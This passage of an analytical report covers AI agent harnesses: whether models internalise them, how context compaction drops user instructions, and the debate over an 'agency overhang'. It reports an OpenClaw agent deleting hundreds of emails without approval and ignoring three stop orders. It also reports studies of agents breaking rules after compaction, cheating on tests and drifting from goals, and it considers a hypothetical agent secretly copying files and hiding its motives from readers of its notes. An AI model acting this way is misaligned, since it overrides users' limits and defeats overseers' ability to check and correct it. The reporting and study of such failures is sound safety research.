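Gai and colleagues trained students with up to 11.5 million parameters on the same traces, and the larger students did better. In Sokoban with backtracking, the largest students outperformed the teacher. With A* search, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 65 points to 13, but no student matched the teacher.

A simpler harness was also easier to learn. In this version of the bracket task, the harness deletes the last four brackets whenever a checker finds a mistake, and the model writes them again. Gai and colleagues report that a student of the original size matched this teacher on familiar strings, but their detailed results are less clear-cut. The base model got 94.7% of familiar strings right, the best student got 97.0%, and a teacher with a perfect checker got 99.6%. When the mix of bracket types changed, the same student scored 67.7% and the teacher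 scored 87.3%.

The third change was to let the model write out more of its reasoning. The task was arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. To work out (7 + 8) × 3, for example, the model reduces 15 to 4, then reduces 4 × 3 = 12 to 1. Gai and colleagues trained models to write out a certain number of the first steps of 20-step problems and then give the answer. Models that wrote few steps did far worse alone than in a harness that checked each step against the correct solution. Accuracy rose sharply between 18 and 19 written steps. From 19 steps on, when the model was writing out nearly the whole calculation, it did as well alone as in the harness.

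### Competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B

Gai and colleagues then tried a more realistic case, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics. The harness, called Branching, arranges calls to the model in a tree. In the largest tree, the model attempts the problem 64 times. It then reads the attempts in groups of four, writes a new solution from each group, and repeats this with the new solutions until one remains, for a total of 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls.

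The base model solved about 31% of 500 test problems in one attempt. The harness with 85 calls reached 43.6%, while students of the same size levelled off at about 36%, which was roughly two-fifths of the harness's gain. The student recovered most of the teacher's improvement when the trees were small, but collapsed when they were three levels deep. Training more of the model's parameters added only 2.2 points, but a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher.

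This is better evidence than the puzzle results, because Branching has no outside checker. The 4-billion-parameter result is harder to interpret, because a model of that size is probably better at mathematics to begin with and could beat the smaller teacher without having learned much of what the harness does. Gai and colleagues also ran Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode switched off, which makes the test less relevant to models that reason at length before they answer.

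A trace can also be too long to imitate. QED-Nano is a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write Olympiad-level proofs. Branching with five to seven calls did not clearly improve its results. A tree of 40 calls did, but its traces ran to about 1.4 million tokens, while the context window held only 262,000. A student model could not have written such a trace in one window, so Gai and colleagues did not train one.

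### Finding a route through a graph

Gai and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a student might fail. Their example task is to decide whether a route leads from one given point to another in a graph, which is a set of points with one-way links between some of them. A graph might have five points, for instance, with links from A to B, A to C, C to D and E to D.

The model in the harness only has to say whether one point links directly to another. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached and works outwards from the start. From A, the search goes like this:

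| Round | Search from | Links the model checks | New points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A to B, C, D and E | B and C |
| 2 | B and C | B to D and E; C to D and E | D |
| 3 | D | D to E | none |

After nine checks, the search has no points left to explore. The list contains A, B, C and D, so there is a route from A to D but none from A to E. For *N* points, the harness needs at most *N*² checks and about 3*N* bits of storage, plus a few counters.

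A student without the harness has to answer from the whole graph in a single run. The argument that it can't always do so uses three classes of problem:

- AC⁰ contains problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and their number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- TC⁰ is the same, but with gates that can also take a majority vote.
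- NL contains yes-or-no problems that a computer could solve with lucky guesses and very little memory. For a route, it could guess the next point each time and remember only where it is and how many steps it has taken.

The proof then runs as follows.

1. Checking one link means looking up one entry in a table, which is in AC⁰. The model's part of the work is therefore very easy.
2. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about its size and numerical precision, a TC⁰ circuit can do anything it does in one pass.
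3. A little written reasoning doesn't change this. If the input has *n* symbols, the theorem lets the student write *c* log₂(*n* + 1) tokens, where *c* is a constant. With two possible tokens, *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, that is 10 tokens, so only 1,024 different texts are possible. A circuit can check them all at once with two extra layers, which keeps the student in TC⁰.
4. An AC⁰ circuit can translate any problem in NL into a question about a route. If a student in TC⁰ could answer every such question, TC⁰ would therefore contain all of NL.
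5. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no student of this kind can find every route, though the harness can.

The assumption in the last step is standard but unproven. The argument shows that a very simple harness can add computing power without better knowledge or a cleverer model. The harness only needs somewhere to store intermediate results and a loop that uses them.

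### What longer reasoning changes

The limit on reasoning is tight. A table of links for 1,000 points has a million entries, so with *c* = 1 the student could write only 20 tokens of reasoning. A larger constant would allow more, but today's leading models can write many thousands of tokens before they answer.

In principle, enough written reasoning removes the obstacle. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and *T* steps of reasoning can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which includes all of NL. According to *On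 the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, the proofs typically have the model write down the current state of a computation and read it back at the next step, so the model's own text replaces the harness's list.

The model needn't write an impractical amount of text either. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, show that such a model can run ordinary algorithms with a fairly small increase in steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies a simplified type of transformer. For finding routes through a network, it derives a reasoning length proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. With 1,000 points and 5,000 links, that is about 50,000 tokens times a constant. In experiments with up to 35 points, reasoning of this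 length gave perfect accuracy.

The theorem also concerns graphs of unlimited size, while real tasks are finite. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate that without written reasoning, 32 layers are enough for any graph of up to 128 points, and 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion. The method is impractical because it needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space for *n* points, which for 128 points is about 2.1 million tokens, or about twice the size of a million-token window.

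These results also cast doubt on whether the theorem explains the puzzle experiments. A student that imitates A* traces writes out the whole search, so its reasoning is far longer than the theorem allows. A simpler explanation is that a tiny model makes too many mistakes when it has to keep track of the board, the queue and the scores by itself. For illustration, if it got 1% of entries wrong, a 200-entry record would be error-free only 13% of the time. The harness avoids such mistakes in the queue by handling it in ordinary code.

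### Harnesses that models have internalised

Other experiments in 2026 had more success, partly because they used better training methods than plain imitation. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, as the student model and ran it in a plain harness based on mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, reviewed each action the student proposed, using guidance from a specialised harness, and replaced poor actions with ones the student could carry out in the plain harness. The researchers then trained the student on the corrected runs and removed both the reviewer and the specialised harness.

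| Success rate (Ye and colleagues) | Untrained, plain harness | Untrained, specialised harness | Trained, plain harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet tasks | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Tasks across several apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Predicting chemical ingredients | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

On average, the trained model did slightly better without the specialised harness than the untrained model did with it. It did worse on chemistry, where the harness supplied knowledge about reactions and a program for checking molecules. The spreadsheet and app harnesses mostly enforced routines, such as inspecting a file before editing it and checking it afterwards, and these were easier to learn.

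The training method also mattered on the chemistry task. When the student was trained to imitate its own runs in the specialised harness, its score stayed at 12%. Training it to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in that harness lowered the score to 3%, because the student kept trying to use tools it no longer had. Training it on corrected runs raised the score to 30%. Gai and colleagues trained their students by plain imitation, so a better method might have narrowed their gap too. But Ye and colleagues relied on a stronger model for the corrections, so their student didn't learn from its own harness alone.

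Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, came closer to having a model teach itself. Their harness had Qwen3-8B write a plan for a mathematics problem before solving it. During training, the model answered without the plan, and a frozen copy that was given the plan scored each token, so the model learned from its own attempts, including its mistakes. Afterwards it solved 69.5% of problems without the harness and 69.1% with it, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. This suggests that a model can internalise a simple planning harness without growing larger. However, the plans used in training drew on reference solutions, and the researchers reported the best score from the whole course of training.

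Planning for longer programming tasks also transfers to some extent. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model on 576 successful runs by GLM-4.7 in Claude Code. Each run had a written plan followed by the work. The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Harness (Thangarajah and colleagues) | Before training, no plan | After training, no plan | After training, own plan |
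|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8% | 52.8% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 42.4% |

In Claude Code, the trained model did nearly as well with its own plan as the untrained model did with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (57.8%). The smaller gains elsewhere suggest that much of what it learned was how to work in Claude Code. Training on another model's successful runs may also have taught it things besides planning.

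### Notes and plans in frontier agents

Zhao and colleagues suggest a way to predict what a model can internalise from its harness. A procedure that depends only on the problem, such as making a plan or checking an answer, should transfer fully. If the harness also supplies stored material, the model can learn how to use that material but not what it contains. Live information, such as web search results or the output of a program that has just run, can't transfer at all.

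One of their experiments illustrates the middle case. A harness for predicting criminal charges retrieved similar past cases for the model to compare. After training, the model worked without the harness and had no past cases in its context, but it still cited a specific one in over 90% of sampled answers. It had learned to reason from precedents even when it had none to read, so it may have invented some of them.

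A notes file combines these kinds of help. A model can learn when to write a note, what to include and when to read it, and the newer Claude models in Anthropic's tests did these things better. But training can't supply the contents of notes on a project that hasn't started, so those have to be kept in the context window or somewhere outside it. Ye and colleagues likewise found that their method couldn't fully transfer context management to the model, which still needed a minimal harness after training.

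The graph example suggests how little outside storage an agent might need. For 1,000 points, the search may take up to a million checks, but the harness only has to store about 3,000 bits between them. Writing out every check would soon fill a model's window, but a model that had learned to keep a short, accurate record of its state could continue indefinitely, as long as software gave it that record at the start of each new window. Models trained to compact their context already work roughly like this.

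The findings of Gai and colleagues are weak evidence that harnesses will stay important for frontier agents. Their experiments used small models and their theorem covers search with very short reasoning, so neither shows that a large model with long reasoning can't internalise planning or the habit of keeping notes. Newer, more capable models have already made some parts of harnesses unnecessary, such as the context resets in Anthropic's application builder. This is consistent with the finding that a stronger student model can do without a harness that a weaker one needed.

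Procedures that a model has internalised may be less dependable in unfamiliar situations. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to track a changing state over 25 steps, at first with every step written out and then with fewer and fewer. As the models learned to skip steps, their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input fell, and in some cases they seem to have learned shortcuts that worked only on familiar kinds. An agent on a long project will often meet situations unlike its training, so a written plan could remain useful even after the model has learned to manage without one.

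Zhao and colleagues warn that a model that has internalised its harness can carry out advanced reasoning without the safety checks that an outside workflow would normally include. A developer can't read, edit or delete a planning habit in the model's weights as they could a plan in a file.

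## What survives a summary: the OpenClaw inbox deletion

Text in an agent's context is easier to lose than a trained habit. When the harness compacts part of a long session's history, an instruction given there survives only if the summary repeats it. In the best-known case, in February 2026, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue said this happened because compaction had lost an instruction to ask first.

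### The deletion

The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and control through chat apps. Yue described the incident on X on 23 February, in posts that Willison (2026) quotes along with a description of the screenshots. Events went roughly like this:

1. For weeks, the agent had sorted a small test inbox without trouble.
2. Yue told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".
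3. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction.
4. The agent began removing emails in bulk. A comment in one command described trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list.
5. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what the agent was doing and then told it three times to stop. It carried on.
6. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

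Almost everything known about the incident comes from Yue, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) treats the incident as reported rather than established. The screenshots show the commands and Yue's messages but not the summary, so they can't confirm that it omitted the instruction. Yue also hadn't ruled out another cause. She had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in OpenClaw's files but thought she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

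According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, when Yue asked the agent afterwards what had happened, it replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question may have mentioned the instruction, and a model can write such a reply without any record of what it had read earlier.

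Compaction also doesn't explain why the orders to stop failed, since Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. Perhaps the harness held new messages until the agent finished its turn. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told Yue a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw, but all three of her orders contained other words.

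### The same failure in a controlled test

The cause Yue gave is plausible because researchers have since reproduced it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an inbox to review and nearly the same instruction to an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a short message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion.

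In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterward. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). One summary recorded a request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional emails and spam. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may mean that the rewritten task still influenced the agent even with the instruction back in its context.

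The test shows that a summary can cause this kind of failure with no change to the model or the user's wishes. It can't establish what happened on Yue's computer, and the model tested was much weaker than the best models of 2026.

### How OpenClaw keeps an agent going

OpenClaw stores its memory in ordinary text files. Its *Memory* documentation describes a daily log, which the agent adds to but never rewrites, and an optional file, MEMORY.md, for longer-lasting material. At the start of a session, the agent reads the logs for that day and the day before. The documentation site Agentic AI lists MEMORY.md as the place for lasting facts, preferences and decisions, and also lists search tools for finding older notes.

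Before compaction, OpenClaw runs an extra turn, invisible to the user, that prompts the agent to save anything important. It is unclear whether this step ran on Yue's computer. A maintainer of OpenClaw warns in VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass* that instructions given only in the chat don't survive compaction, but MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, do. After the deletions, Yue's agent saved to memory the rule that it must show the plan and get approval before acting.

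Even a saved rule is only text, which the model may ignore. The maintainer says "Prompts aren't enforcement" and recommends permission gates, which are harness code that blocks certain actions until the user approves them. A gate on the delete command would have prevented the unapproved deletions regardless of what the summary contained.

A timer also starts OpenClaw at intervals, so it can check a list of duties and act without a message from the user. Each time, it can read its notes and continue with the same accounts, because it keeps its access to them. Krebs on Security (2026) explains that OpenClaw is most useful when it can manage the user's inbox and calendar, run programs, browse the web and connect to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Signal.

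### A harness that spread in weeks

None of this needed a new model, because Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw to connect to models people already used. It came out in November 2025. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reports that over 114,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by 30 January 2026. Tom's Hardware links OpenClaw to a shortage of Mac minis. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, and speakers debated the incident on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

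It is harder to establish how many people use OpenClaw. People can star a project without installing it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that an OpenClaw agent built at a developer's request, had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week. But these agents had posted little more than 100,000 messages, or about one for every 15 agents, so most were probably inactive. Some copies of OpenClaw also ran without the knowledge of the computers' owners. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers.

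OpenClaw 2.0, released by September, changed installation, memory, automations and security, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). OpenClaw is a clear example of fast spread, one of the three meanings of "abrupt", but it is not evidence that the models inside it became better at long plans.

### Three kinds of persistence

A goal or rule can last from one context window to the next in different ways.

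- **The harness restates it.** Standing instructions go into every call, and Anthropic's application builder regularly inserts the original specification. The text returns however badly the agent summarises.
- **It is a disposition in the weights.** A model trained to refuse certain requests will tend to refuse them in every new window, with no notes at all.
- **It arose during the run.** The keep list in Yue's case is an example. Such a plan is in neither the weights nor the standing instructions, so it needs a note or a summary to survive.

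Yue's instruction came from a person, but the harness treated it as part of the history, so a summary could lose it as easily as a plan the agent had made along the way.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports measurements that fit this distinction. Seven models each received a rule, worked through a long series of harmless tasks and then got a request that would break the rule. They never broke it with the full history in view, but did so in 30% of runs after one compaction. The table shows how much violations rose for seven of the nine rules.

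| Rule (Chen) | Rise in violations after compaction, in points |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | 62 |
| Spend no more than $100 | 43 |
| Don't delete a production database | 14 |
| Don't read a secret login key | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Don't disable audit logs | 0 |

The first three are company rules that no model could have learned from training. The last four match norms that models often follow without instructions, so losing the text made little or no difference.

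The rule's location also mattered. In a smaller test on company rules, violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness keeps. They rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user and by 45 when it was a memory entry. The memory entry did badly because it was in the history, where the harness could summarise it away. OpenClaw's MEMORY.md avoids this problem because the harness loads it from disk.

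Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. Each figure below is the share of 15 runs in which the agent broke the rule.

| Writer of the summary (Chen) | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule far less often than the other models when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in over half of its runs when it worked from theirs. Chen concludes that the model that writes the summary causes the failure. That is mostly right, but the acting model matters too, since Claude broke the rule much less often than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summary.

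The size of the effect depends on how short the summary has to be, and Chen deliberately chose tight limits. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

A harness can prevent most of this by moving rules into the first group. Chen's version copies the rules into the new context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Wang and colleagues keep a separate list of the user's constraints, and over 90% of those constraints survived.

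### Goals survive better than limits

Summaries lose some kinds of instructions more often than others. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which people gave instructions as the work went on. They found 269 constraints, 81% of which survived the next summary. The summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the requirements about what to build from its own files, but an instruction like "don't touch this folder" may exist only in the conversation.

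An agent that loses only its limits is more dangerous than one that also loses its goal, because it keeps working. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested the effect of losing only the limits. Agents crossed their limits in 87% of runs when compaction removed those limits, but never with the full history or with a shortened history that kept them. The violations therefore came from losing the limits, not from shortening the context itself.

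Estimates of how often summaries keep such limits vary widely. Wang and colleagues report that their summarisers kept 17% of constraints on average, compared with the 81% in real coding sessions. The team mostly used weaker models, and its chat tests joined about 128 unrelated conversations into one history, which could make an early instruction look irrelevant by the end. But no summariser kept more than 29% of the constraints taken from real software projects, so the artificial histories don't fully explain the gap.

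Agents can also break rules that are still in their context. When agents cheated in the tests by Salle and colleagues, they started before the first compaction.

### Goal drift

An agent can also drift from its goal while the full text of that goal is still in its context. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens and found that all of them drifted to some degree under pressure. This appeared to be partly because the agents increasingly copied patterns from their own history as it grew.

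Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each agent managed a fictional fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged it to favour companies with low emissions. They measured drift from the money invested for and against the assigned goal:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money for the goal − money against it) / total money

An agent with 80% of its money in the right stocks scores 0.2, and one with none of its money in them scores 1. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted, while the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at almost exactly zero for 30 steps.

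But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already strayed from the goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably across the tests. Some of the others identified the right goal and bought the right stocks with new money, but didn't sell the wrong ones.

Another test changed the goal in the system message after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch to the new goal. So even when the harness restates a goal in every call, a long history of doing something else can outweigh it. Starting again with an empty context window might help.

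These models are now old, and the results varied with the setting. The trend towards steadier agents also has risks as well as benefits. Menon and colleagues point out that deceptive models are currently less dangerous because they fail to hold a goal over long contexts, and that an agent which resists drift may also resist correction.

### Harmful plans and readable notes

A misaligned goal in the weights would return in every context window, like the refusals in Chen's tests, even if someone deleted the agent's notes. A plan for reaching that goal would be easier to lose. If an agent secretly copied files to an outside server in one window, it would have to find out in the next that it had done so. It could leave itself a note, rely on the summary, or look at the server and work out the plan again. Working it out again would leave no notes, but it would probably work only for plans simple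 enough for the model to arrive at repeatedly.

External memory can therefore make a harmful plan last longer, but it also leaves text that people can read. That readability is the basis of an argument that agency supplied by a harness is safer than agency produced by fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). A harness turns a model into an agent by giving it a goal in words, prompting it for a plan and passing along each subgoal as text. People can read and change all of this, unlike a goal that ends up in the weights because training selected for success at long tasks.

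The argument implies that developers should fine-tune models to give honest, helpful answers but avoid training them to achieve large results in the world, and should get agency from the harness instead. They should also be careful about testing large numbers of harnesses on one fixed task, because the search could favour a kind of agency that nobody wrote down. Automated searches such as RiseHarness come fairly close to doing this, although people can still read the code they produce.

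Developers have not followed the first recommendation, since they train models on long tasks. If training has given a model goals of its own, its readable notes are less reassuring, because the model would have a reason to misrepresent those goals.

Notes can mislead without any intent to deceive. "Move the backups to server B" records a step but not the motive. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of how compaction affects coding agents, makes the related point that a summary restates the agent's position in another voice, which can change what looks settled and how much caution seems warranted. A person who reads only the summary would get the same altered picture. The full session log is better evidence, if the harness keeps one.

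Someone also has to read the text. Sonnet 3.7's notes on Pokémon ran to nearly a million characters, and few users would read that much about their own inbox. Another AI model could read it for them and flag anything odd, but it would also struggle when the notes leave out motives. Some memory isn't readable at all, such as the encrypted items Codex uses to carry its state past compaction.

In Yue's case, the text was clear. The agent's commands appeared in the chat as it ran them, with comments describing what they would delete. Yue read them within minutes but couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

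## Would a change of infrastructure bring a sudden jump?

New agent software can spread quickly, as OpenClaw did within weeks, but a sudden jump in coherence would also need existing models to have much more capability than current software draws out. People have predicted such a jump since 2023, when programmers first turned GPT-4 into an agent.

### The agency overhang

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which appeared soon after GPT-4, let the model prompt itself in a loop. Such programs split planning and acting into separate calls. One call might read or write a memory file, and another might judge whether the last action worked.

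*The Agency Overhang* (2023), a post from that period, treats these programs as a warning. It defines agency as the ability to make and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company. Its argument has four steps:

1. Models like GPT-4 already beat people at many quick mental tasks but are bad at long plans.
2. They seem to have latent planning ability, which a harness can draw out.
3. The gap will close at some point, through a better harness, new training methods or a new kind of model.
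4. It could close suddenly during training, or over weeks or months, and people may underestimate how quickly a fairly harmless system could become dangerous.

The post leaves open how far a harness could take GPT-4, but it argues that the danger is the same however the gap closes, so showing that harnesses add little would answer only part of the argument. It proposes to stop training more powerful models, because each one widens the gap, and to study agents built from weaker models first.

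Some of its narrower predictions have come true. It predicted that developers would fine-tune models to act more coherently inside a harness, as OpenAI later did for compaction. It also suggested that a model could improve its own harness without much computing power, and automated harness searches now do this.

AutoGPT and its imitators worked badly, but in a later version of the argument, the overhang still remained because public projects had put little effort into memory or executive function (the control of plans and attention). On this view, capabilities would jump once someone did that work properly, though perhaps less sharply than some feared, because agents might work partially before they worked well.

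By 2025, people who believed in the overhang had turned their attention to safety testing. They accepted that developers were using up the easy improvements, even as larger models created room for new ones. They mainly argued that people consistently underestimate the overhang. A test makes a model look safer than it is unless the testers can get more out of the model than AI engineers will manage two, five or even ten years later.

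### What has happened since AutoGPT

Developers have since put a great deal of work into memory and planning. A commenter on *The Agency Overhang* who had tested AutoGPT and read its code expected that a context window of about 32,000 tokens, plus small refinements, would produce very good planning. Some windows now hold about thirty times as many tokens. Agents did become far better at planning, but it took three years and many new models.

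METR's measurements show fast progress without an obvious break. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached little more than two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps. In November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The longest horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours, measured on new and harder tasks.

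This record might not show a jump caused by a harness, because METR mostly uses its own harnesses and a new point on the chart usually represents a new model. But when METR compared its harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, it found no clear difference.

The best recent candidate for a step change came with a new model, Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support that reading, but argues that the step becomes part of a general acceleration when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Steady progress inside a company can therefore look like a jump to outsiders, who see only what the company releases. The same would apply to a privately developed harness.

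### Harness gains in months of progress

METR's trend offers a way to judge how large a harness gain is. If a harness multiplies a model's time horizon by *g*, ordinary progress would produce the same gain in

months of trend = 3.6 × log₂(*g*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings, and each doubling takes 3.6 months. The last column of the table uses METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling.

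| Time horizon multiplied by | Months of trend, at 3.6 per doubling | Months of trend, at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 23.3 |

The faster models improve, the smaller the lead a given harness gain provides. A tenfold gain would now put its owner one year ahead, down from almost two. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, likewise estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no sign of one yet.

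Suppose, for illustration, that coherence became dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours. Starting from 27 hours, the trend would reach that level in just under seven months. A harness that doubled the horizon would bring the date forward by 3.6 months. To reach 100 hours at once, a harness would have to nearly quadruple the horizon.

AISI has measured a larger gain. Its twentyfold increase in the token budget multiplied the frontier horizon on cybersecurity tasks by seven, which equals about ten months of progress on METR's trend, or six to eight months on AISI's own faster trend at the smaller budget. Anyone can make this change in a minute by editing a setting, so it counts as abrupt, even though ordinary progress would have produced the same gain within a year.

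The conversion is rough, partly because METR chooses a suitable harness for each model it tests, so its trend already reflects some progress in harnesses as well as training. A tenfold gain can also represent different amounts of improvement, depending on the starting point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A harness tested on a weak model could seem to provide a year of progress while improving the agent only modestly, though today's leading models are well past the 2 to 30 minute range.

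Measurement error could hide a fairly large harness gain. In January, METR (2026) put the usual error bars on a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the latest models. If someone measured the horizon with a new harness once and compared it with a published figure, even a doubling could be hard to tell from chance. Comparing two harnesses on the same tasks is more precise, because the two results share many errors.

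The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer, a tenfold gain in horizon would equal about 11 to 13 months of progress on the trend.

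### The case that harnesses add little

Sceptics replied in 2025 that harnesses had added almost nothing to general-purpose programming by agents working alone. They accepted that specialised harnesses had beaten simple ones on narrower tasks, such as writing kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. But they argued that for general work, a developer could get much or all of the benefit by giving the model a few general tools and training it heavily with reinforcement learning. They thought harnesses would probably matter little at least until AI systems were writing large numbers of them.

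Perplexity's answer to OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool for researching questions on the web, was a good counterexample at the time. Perplexity, an AI search company, built its version in about two weeks, which left little time for training. It scored about 21% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, compared with about 27% for OpenAI's. Perplexity's version therefore seems to owe much of its ability to software that repeatedly searched, combined and refined results. The sceptics could still be right about programming, since both tools were built for research.

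Some sceptics also doubted that the best harness available in three years would help more than waiting six months for a better model. They pointed out that METR had worked hard on its own harnesses and outdone many commercial ones of the time, yet gained little compared with half a year of further training. Six months of progress multiplied the time horizon by about 2.6 at the 2025 doubling time, and multiplies it by 3.2 at the late-2026 rate. A harness that raised the horizon more than that, with the weights unchanged, would be evidence against the sceptics. AISI's sevenfold gain is larger, but whether it counts against them depends partly on whether a bigger token budget counts as a better harness. No comparable gain from a change in harness design has appeared on general software work.

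The sceptics' condition about AI-written harnesses has begun to be met. Automated searches for better harnesses have mostly raised scores on new tasks by a few points, although agents that rewrote their harness while playing a single game sometimes improved far more.

Training also limits how much overhang can remain. Reinforcement learning should bring out most of what a model can do on tasks similar to those it trains on, at least with a similar budget. For example, training released an overhang when it produced reasoning models. The remaining uncertainty is about messy work that is hard to score. One way to set a rough ceiling on the overhang is to assume that, with a good enough harness, a model could do messy work as well as it does the kind of task it trained on.

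Recent figures suggest that this ceiling is high. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measurements with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If a new harness closed that whole gap, the gain on real work would equal 18 or 19 months of progress on METR's trend. It almost certainly wouldn't close all of it, because much real work is harder than the benchmark tasks. Naam takes the gap as evidence that the forecasts are too high, but it is also where an overhang would be hardest to rule out.

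*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher, reports by contrast that in February 2026 agents did better on some very long projects than their measured time horizons suggested. The essay includes a guess that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them. Today's agents could therefore be closer to any coherence threshold, or further from it, than measurements suggest, whatever harness they use.

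### Whether building agents early prevents a jump

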